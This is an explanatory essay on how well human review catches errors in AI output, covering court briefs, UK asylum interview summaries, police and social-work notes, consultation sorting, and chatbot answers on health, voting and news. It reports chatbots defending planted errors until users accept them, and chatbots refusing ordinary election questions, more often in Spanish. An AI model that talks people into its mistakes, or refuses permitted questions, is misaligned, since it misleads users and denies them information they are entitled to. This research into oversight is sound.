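These times are guesses, but at these rates, checking a brief with 30 citations for invented cases would take half an hour, and checking it for misdescribed ones would take seven and a half hours. Finding misdescribed cases also requires legal judgement, since the checker must decide whether each decision supports the argument. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a guide for lawyers, warns that a quick skim can miss a misdescribed case, because the case often comes from a related area of law.

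These errors had already appeared in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous. Charlotin counts ten invented cases and seven misrepresented ones in it. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. In 2025, the Delaware judge who later heard *Leiske* reviewed a motion by a man representing himself. The man had attributed a quotation to a real case, but the case was about an arrest warrant and the quotation was on a different subject (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). The judge could not find the quotation in any decision, in Delaware or elsewhere.

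Better tools probably reduce the errors that are easy to catch more than those that are hard to catch. A chatbot connected to a legal database is less likely to invent a case, but it can still misread the one it finds. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. Those tools are now old, but the same kind of problem remains. A fall in Charlotin's count could therefore mean that briefs contain fewer errors, or that opponents and judges miss a larger share of them.

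### Summaries of asylum interviews

Since April 2026, the UK Home Office officials who decide asylum claims have had GPT-4o summaries of claimants' interviews. The interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In a pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with summaries took 23 minutes less (32%) to review a transcript than those without.

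Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026) objects in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is probably too strong, because some officials in the pilot used the summary to refresh their memory of a case, and people read a long document faster when they know what it is about. But the evaluation doesn't show whether officials saved time by reading faster or by skipping pages.

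Unlike in ordinary use, technical specialists in the pilot reviewed every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. A sample of decisions showed no difference in quality between those made with summaries and those made without. That is reassuring about fully checked summaries, but it provides little evidence about the unchecked ones that officials now receive. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that officials are not required to verify AI output against the original material.

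Later checks were less favourable. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists examined 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, about 15% of the original sample, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. These figures may not be comparable with the pilot's 9%, since the marking criteria may have changed.

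The Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation that wants the tools suspended, estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of about 70,000 summaries. The Home Office hasn't published the real number of summaries, and the group based its estimate on the average monthly caseload, so 70,000 may be much too high. But even if there were only 10,000 summaries, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 were unfit, and the specialists found 30. Officials can report a bad summary to a feedback inbox, which Illingworth says received seven reports in four months. Either officials didn't notice most of the bad summaries or they didn't report them.

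An official who suspects a mistake can check the summary against the transcript, which many doctors don't have. In the pilot, however, the summaries gave no page references. With a reference, an official could check one page instead of searching through 50. The designers left references out to keep the tool simple, and some officials said the omission reduced the time the tool saved. The Home Office's other AI tool, which answers questions about conditions in claimants' home countries, cites its sources, and users in its pilot found the information and references sufficient for 82% of queries.

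References help readers check only what is in the summary, not what it omits. One of the five criteria on the specialists' marking form is whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on that criterion alone can't make the summary fail. The claimant, who is best placed to notice an omission, may correct the record of the interview but does not see the summary.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office OpenAI Asylum Tools Probe Weighed* (2026), the Home Office says that trained officials make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. How much protection this gives depends on whether officials have time to read the records. Inspectors who examined asylum casework in the second half of 2025, before all officials had the summaries, found that pressure to clear cases had already contributed to worse decisions. The Electronic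 Immigration Network reports that the chief inspector called the quality of decisions "unacceptable".

### How one missing sentence changes a decision

Suppose a man writes in his statement that police arrested him in April 2021. Early in his interview, he describes an arrest in October 2021. On page 38 of the transcript, he explains that the police arrested him twice. The AI summary reads, "Police arrested the claimant in October 2021 and held him for nine days."

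That sentence is true, but an official who compares the summary with the written statement sees two dates for what looks like one arrest, and may conclude that the man is making it up. Many asylum claims have little evidence besides the claimant's own account, so the apparent contradiction could be enough for a refusal.

The official in this invented case checked the summary, which made things worse. Comparing each sentence of the summary with the transcript would not have helped either, because the transcript does mention the October arrest. The official would have had to look for an explanation without any sign that one existed. Reading the whole interview or asking the man about the two dates would have uncovered it. A manager who reviewed the refusal using the same summary would probably agree with it.

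A summary can therefore influence a decision even when the official chooses freely, because the software has selected the facts the official considers. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group makes the same point, that both tools create new text for the official to consider instead of simply indexing existing sources.

Software may also select different facts for different people. In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this by having language models summarise real care records from 617 older people twice, once with the person's gender switched. In one pair of summaries, Google's Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", but described a woman with the same record as "independent" despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council officer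 deciding how much help to offer would see only one of these summaries, and it would read well.

### Notes by social workers and police officers

Social workers who use AI to write up a visit can check the note against their memory or any recording the council has kept, as doctors do with an AI scribe's notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 local authorities for a report published in 2026. One social worker described a note that recorded suicidal thoughts the person had never mentioned. The interviews can't show how common such errors are, but this one could affect a family for years, because later social workers rely on the file and weren't at the visit.

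Police in parts of the US use similar software to draft reports from body camera audio. The officer who signs the report was at the scene and can usually check the video. In a test of such software in Heber City, Utah, the microphone picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the resulting report said an officer had turned into a frog. That error is easy to spot, but an officer could more easily miss a sentence that attributes one person's words to another.

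It is hard to find out how often officers miss errors in reports written with Draft One, the best-known of these products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that the software did not keep its original draft after the officer finished with it. Without that draft, a court can't tell which words came from the officer, and a police chief can't count the errors officers corrected. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report.

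Some uses of AI are unacceptable even when someone checks the text carefully. One English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case and asked it to write a victim's statement that would get the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Even if someone had checked every fact in the statement against the transcript, it would not have been the mother's own account of her feelings.

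### Sorting consultation responses

The UK government has had better results with Consult, a tool that sorts the public's answers to official consultations. The software proposes a list of themes, which officials can correct, and then labels each answer with the themes it contains. Officials checked the labels in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, which had more than 2,000 responses. In the government's 2025 evaluation, the software had an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines the share of the software's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found, so a tool with 76% on both would score 0.76.

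A quarter of the labels were wrong or missing, which would be disastrous in asylum cases, but the evaluation found that this hardly affected the ranking of the themes. If 400 people object to the cost of a licence and the software finds 370 of them, ministers still learn that cost is a major complaint. Officials can also judge a label in seconds, because they have each answer in front of them and it is usually only a few sentences long.

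Officials don't have to check every answer. For a review of the water industry, the government said that its AI tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours and that experts then spent 22 hours checking. That is only 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all closely. But a random sample of 500 is enough to estimate the share of wrongly labelled responses to within about four percentage points. A sample can easily miss a single response with an important argument that nobody else made, such as a surgeon's warning about a particular drug, so officials would need to look for those separately.

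### Feasible and nominal review

| Text | What the reviewer can compare it with | Measured errors | Is the original kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court brief | The cited decisions | No overall rate | Yes |
| Asylum summary | The interview transcript | 9% unfit in the pilot, 15–22% in later checks | Yes |
| Social care note | Memory, and any recording | No rate from the interviews | Depends on the council |
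| Police report | Memory and body-camera video | No rate published by the maker | Usually the video, often not the AI draft |
| Deloitte's report | The cited books and judgments | 14 fewer references after correction | Yes |
| Consultation labels | The responses | F1 score of 0.76 | Yes |

Review is feasible when the job includes opening the original material and leaves time to do it. Having the original available is not enough, since the lawyers, the prosecutors and Deloitte could all have looked up their sources, and asylum officials have the transcript. Wingate's clerks now get the cited cases attached to the draft, and the officials who checked Consult's labels had the responses beside them. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, by contrast, the firm had a policy, a training course and two people checking citations, but the lawyer who signed the brief could file it without opening any of the cases.

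An office can tell which kind of review it has by checking how much time it allows. If an asylum official needs 72 minutes to read a transcript properly and managers allow 49 because there is a summary, the official can't do all the reading that the minister described to Parliament, unless the summary cuts reading time by about a third. The Home Office could test whether officials still read properly in the shorter time by giving them transcripts whose summaries omit an important fact and counting how many officials find it.

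## What if the person asking is the only one checking?

Someone who asks a public chatbot about chest pain or a voting deadline gets an answer within seconds, and nobody else reads it first. Hiring reviewers would not change this. More than a billion people use AI. Suppose a billion of them ask one question a day, professionals review 1% of the answers, and each review takes a minute. The reviews would take about 167,000 hours a day. If each reviewer can check answers for six hours a day, the companies would need nearly 28,000 reviewers working every day, and 99% of the answers would still go out unread. Reviewing every answer would take about 2.8 million people.

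One question a day is probably too low an estimate for regular users, who include roughly 25% of American adults according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Reviewers would also have to cover every subject and language, and they would know nothing about the user except what the user had typed. Users therefore have to check the answers themselves, usually without a reviewer's expertise.

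### Symptoms described to a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study from the University of Oxford, shows how badly it can go when the person asking is the only one checking. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right step for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering.

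The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which can search the web) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
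|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chose the right step | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they chose the right course of action, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

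The first problem was that people left out information when they described their symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message lacked something the model needed. One person with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the one who said the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room, and nothing in that answer indicated that a detail was missing.

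The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random. One person trusted the AI because it "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which is a good way for someone without medical training to check an answer.

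The study may somewhat exaggerate the gap between the models and the people. It counted an answer as right if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants were also not ill, whereas a real patient can feel where the pain is but may be too frightened to describe it well.

All three models are now more than two years old, and current ones would probably do much better on their own. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether users would benefit. A newer chatbot could reduce the first loss by asking when the headache started, as a doctor would. The second loss may be harder to reduce, because people still have to decide which suggestion to believe.

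### Voting rules and news

Before the November 2026 elections, Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, put common voting questions from Google's autocomplete to seven AI products. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

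Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

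In a separate test in September, ISD found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% left out something useful, such as a deadline. In two answers, Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. A voter could have caught this in seconds on an official website.

The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI, and CyberScoop reports that their error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in three states in 2026. But when asked who was running in the primaries for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. Like other omissions, a missing candidate is hard for a reader to notice.

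The largest broadcaster-led test of chatbots' news answers is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that Gemini did worst, with such problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

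The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, and a true statement can have a bad source, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while hallucinated details and outdated information affected 20%. The journalists did this work in June and July 2025, according to a companion BBC/EBU guide, and the products have changed since. The EBU was still citing the 45% a year later, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

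A newer but much smaller test had better results. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked such claims and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

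A search engine is the fairest comparison because most people without a chatbot would use one. Chatbots did better than search engines on propaganda. In the Oxford study they did worse at naming medical conditions, perhaps because a question about a headache, unlike one about a famous monastery, often leaves out information the model needs.

### Who checks and who copies

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle a chatbot's errors as they work. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students, who used a chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a science article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the chatbot to give specific wrong answers and defend them. Participants had 15 minutes per task and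 could use a search engine.

In the trip task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. Those who kept few pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes corrected the pasted text. They also tended to read the task carefully before asking the chatbot anything. One said, "I had a rough outline in my mind", and so had something to compare the answer with.

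Some people had doubts and still accepted the errors. The chatbot defended its ranking by claiming, for example, that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. Users asked sensible follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but they asked the chatbot that had made the mistake instead of searching for whether matches burn without oxygen, which would have settled the question. One participant explained the disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". The management consultants who challenged GPT-4 had the same difficulty.

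These patterns don't prove that copying causes people to miss errors. Someone who doesn't care about an imaginary trip will copy more and check less. Participants were also told to use the chatbot, and unlike real chatbots, it was instructed to defend a mistake. People planning a trip with their own money might look up the ticket prices.

Even when people notice errors, they may not become much more careful. Anthis and colleagues showed people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures, and then let them bid to use it. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, it would be worth an average of 45 cents per use after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. People's bids fell by less than a third as much as the tool's value. This comparison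 is rough, because success also depended on the instructions people wrote for the tool.

Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. A person who sees a chatbot fail at something simple may therefore not take it as a stronger warning than a failure at something hard. These participants also saw every failure, followed by a summary of the error rate, while a chatbot user often never learns that an answer was wrong, or learns it only after acting on it, for example by going to a polling station that is closed.

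### What can replace the reviewer?

The simplest substitute for a second checker is a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. Because it appears under every answer, it can make users more suspicious but can't help them tell which answers to doubt. A warning about a particular answer is more useful, provided that the model's expressed uncertainty matches its errors. But Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models expressed uncertainty at the wrong times and explanations intended to reduce overreliance backfired.

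Links give users something independent to check, if they open them. Surveys disagree about how many do.

- In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did.
- In the institute's 2026 survey, 42% of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through, according to GIJN.
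- Only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked on links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

The link also has to lead to the right place. States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. If half of all answers had that link and 42% of voters followed it, voters would check about one answer in five. Spanish speakers have a further problem. In Gardner's report, only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

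A chatbot that refuses to answer can't give a wrong date. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict election questions on its chatbot. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were all opening up to questions about the midterms, according to Nix (2026) in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*. Refusal protects people only if they then find a better source, and it can affect some voters more than others. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

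A chatbot can refer users to another source instead of leaving them with nothing. In early 2024 Anthropic announced a US trial in which election questions to Claude would trigger a pop-up linking to TurboVote, a voting information site run by a nonprofit. The pop-up still only offers a link, but it is more prominent than a citation at the end of a paragraph.

Handing conversations over to a person is feasible if it is rare. If one in 10,000 of the billion daily questions went to a person for ten minutes, the companies would need about 2,800 staff a day, a tenth of the number needed to review 1% of answers. The software would still have to pick the right conversations, and it would miss those where the user left out the alarming symptom. Advice to see a doctor may not be enough either. In the Oxford study, people using chatbots and the control group both underestimated how urgent their problem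 was, with no significant difference between the groups.

Testing before release can protect everyone who later asks the same question, but companies have to test with real people. Bean and colleagues did this and compared their results with two common substitutes. When they used medical exam questions on the same conditions, in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. When they had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its scores did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult.

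Testing also has to continue after release, because deadlines and the products change. Full Fact, which asked questions daily, found that one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer it had given before. Testing with real users costs little compared with reviewing the answers they get. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, though the doctors' and researchers' time would add to that.

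## Which changes to the review catch more errors?

Training alone was not enough in Qazi's trial, so the same team tried changing what physicians see beside a chatbot's recommendation. Other researchers had reviewers answer the question themselves first, or had a second model read the output before any person did. Some of these changes clearly help, though many of the tests used planted errors or artificial tasks.

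### A traffic light beside the answer

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, researchers gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case, but the researchers had planted a serious error in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a note giving ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation.

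Under the trial's registered plan, three models determined the light's colour: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. Each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 85% of the time, ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% average 70%, so the physician would see a red light.

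Physicians with the note and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. By comparison, flawed advice lowered scores by about 14 points in the team's earlier trial, though that trial used an older ChatGPT. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians did about 15 points better on those. The trial tested the note and the light together, so we can't tell which helped.

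A simple signal of AI confidence seems to work as well as a precise one. In the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), people judged statements correctly 72.5% of the time when they saw one of three levels of AI confidence, 72.3% when they saw the AI's exact probability and 68.9% when they saw neither. But they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. A green light probably makes doctors look less closely too, which is a problem if the light is wrong.

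### When the checking models make the same mistake

Planted errors are an easy test for a traffic light because the rating models did not make them. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a planted error from the team's earlier trial. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered recommendation said she had ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case. A second model could notice that the test was missing by reading the case.

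In a clinic, the chatbot itself makes the errors, and a checking model trained on much the same text may make them too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how often models make the same errors on exam questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

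Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the model that checks it also gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would be wrong on only about ten of the chatbot's 100 errors and could catch the other 90. If it shared half of the chatbot's errors, it would miss 50. Approving those 50 answers would be worse than not checking them, because approval encourages the doctor to review them less carefully.

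*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between the errors of accurate models, and between those of models from the same developer. If a clinic uses one model to check another from the same company, the second may therefore miss more of the first one's errors than the clinic expects, even if both are excellent.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. The researchers gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent and agree with each other.

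### A second model as the first reader

A second model can also read every output and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested such a checker on 1,285 real exchanges at the Mayo Clinic, in which 112 patients asked a chatbot about preparing for and recovering from surgery or other procedures. Two physicians judged each exchange independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. The physicians marked 357 of the chatbot's answers as wrong. The checker caught 322 of these (90%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 correct answers (5%).

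The checker ran on the same model as the chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could have repeated its errors. It probably did well because it could compare each answer with approved clinical guidance, including material the chatbot had not retrieved. This suggests that giving a checker independent evidence can matter more than using a different model. The physicians also defined "wrong" broadly enough to include failing to answer a question the chatbot should have answered, which is much easier to spot than a wrong dose.

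At a clinic where 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a checker with the same rates would flag 18 of the errors and 53 correct drafts. Doctors would then read 71 drafts instead of 1,000. About one in four of those would be wrong, rather than one in 50, which should also keep the doctors more alert.

Some models are much worse at leaving correct work alone. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations. One task was to find a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The models saw customer reviews, always including one that would expose a wrong recommendation, and they rejected over 99% of the wrong recommendations.

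But the worst checker also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. That rate rose to 96% when the assistant added a detailed account of how it had supposedly verified its choice. Written reasons made the human screeners at MIT Solve more likely to follow recommendations, but they made some of these models more likely to reject them. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for most of this effect, while the detailed accounts barely affected two Claude Opus models. Some of the false alarms arose because the checkers couldn't tell which restaurant each review described. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced the false alarms but didn't eliminate them.

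A checker that rejected every draft would catch every error, so a clinic also has to test its checker on correct drafts. If the checker rejected 58% of the clinic's 980 correct drafts, doctors would have to reread 568 of them.

### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

The fact-checking experiment also tested which cases people should handle. In its first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy it. Between those values, they did better than GPT-4o, and at an estimate of 50% they were right 62% of the time.

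Agarwal and colleagues therefore let GPT-4o decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. In a second stage, they compared this arrangement with others, using new participants.

| Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see GPT-4o's estimate | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
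| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Sending only the doubtful cases to people worked best, but it beat GPT-4o alone by just 1.6 percentage points. Showing those people GPT-4o's estimate made almost no difference.

The researchers then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, assuming people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. The share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. Accuracy would be 86.7%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone and 83.0% if people made every decision with Sol's help. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, so we can't infer from this how much a doctor with a patient's record would add.

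Confident errors escape this kind of review entirely. Sol was wrong on 13.6% of the statements. Given the cut-offs, between half and two thirds of those errors must have been in statements that no person would see. (Some were not Sol's fault. When the researchers inspected 20 of its supposed errors, they blamed 12 on a wrong or ambiguous answer key.)

Suppose a clinic's software marks 100 of 1,000 drafts as doubtful, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors. Doctors used to give every draft one minute and catch a third of the errors. They now spend three minutes on each doubtful draft and catch 70% of the errors in those drafts.

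| | Doctors read all 1,000 | Doctors read the 100 doubtful drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1,000 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Errors in the drafts they read | 20 | 12 |
| Errors caught | About 7 | About 8 |
| Errors that get through | About 13 | About 12 |
| Errors that get through perfect doctors | 0 | 8 |

The clinic cuts the time by 70% and does slightly better, but the eight confident errors will still reach patients no matter how careful its doctors become.

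This example assumes that the software's uncertainty estimates help identify errors. If they were no better than chance, the 100 drafts would contain only two errors. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's estimates using a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers, so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. Few clinics have a comparable database for their drafts.

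A clinic can also choose drafts for review by their content instead of the model's confidence. If the software has no access to vaccination records, a rule could send a doctor every draft that mentions a vaccination. This would have caught the invented hepatitis B injection regardless of the model's confidence.

### Answering before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think first, for example by having them record their own answer before seeing the machine's. The aim is to give them something to compare it with, like the rough outline that helped one participant plan the Copenhagen trip. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) report in *Usable Is Not Enough* that a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that such techniques reduced overreliance, though people liked them less than easier interfaces.

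A test published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before listening. The other half gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

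The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also didn't match the recording, another sign that something was broken.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The two groups' results changed differently over the four blocks (*p* = .04), but in a simple comparison of the last block alone, chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that answering first does harm, and it shows no sign of a benefit.

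In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong final answer matched the AI's. The group that answered before seeing the AI's classifications did about as well on those initial answers as it had at the start. Some of them then changed correct answers to wrong ones because they didn't trust their own answers enough.

The physicians' confidence in their own answers had fallen even though their accuracy had not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. An accuracy note like the one in the traffic-light trial could do similar harm if the software gets worse and nobody updates the note.

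This AI only classified sounds and gave no reasons. A chatbot's reasons could have made its errors more persuasive or given the physicians something to check. The participants had almost no other information about the patient. And few chatbots drop from 90% accuracy to 0% within half an hour of work.

Thinking first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped if doctors saw them afterwards.

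The time this takes depends on the task. A radiologist can note a diagnosis in seconds, but a doctor who writes a full reply before opening the draft no longer needs the draft. A quicker version would be to jot down the two or three points a good reply must cover. Comparing the draft with this list might help doctors notice omissions, but the heart-sound results are a good reason to test the method before relying on it.

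### Evidence to check instead of reasons to believe

If reviewers give up correct answers because they lack confidence in them, evidence might help them more than another opinion. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. In the experiment, 80 people hired online judged difficult claims, half of them false. Some saw only the claim, while others saw it with either ChatGPT's verdict and explanation or ten passages from Wikipedia.

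| What people saw | Right overall | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not compared here |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than those who had no help. Some said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

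ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. At that rate, out of 100 claims, people who read passages instead of explanations would correctly judge about four more of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but about six fewer of those it got right. They would also take two and a half hours longer. Current models make fewer errors, so replacing explanations with passages would now help people catch fewer errors and could lead them to reject more correct answers. Reading the sources is still worthwhile when accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one, as with a drug dose.

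Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. This reduced overreliance, but people did no better than with the passages. Poor arguments may be part of the reason. For example, when told to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted it. Showing the passages and the explanation together was also no better than showing the passages alone.

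Explanations did better in Spitzer's experiment, where radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust GPT-4. But when GPT-4's diagnosis was right, the radiologists followed it 91% of the time if its reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if its reasoning was faulty. If they had been checking every step, the faulty reasoning should have made some of them doubt the diagnosis. Perhaps they recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the steps.

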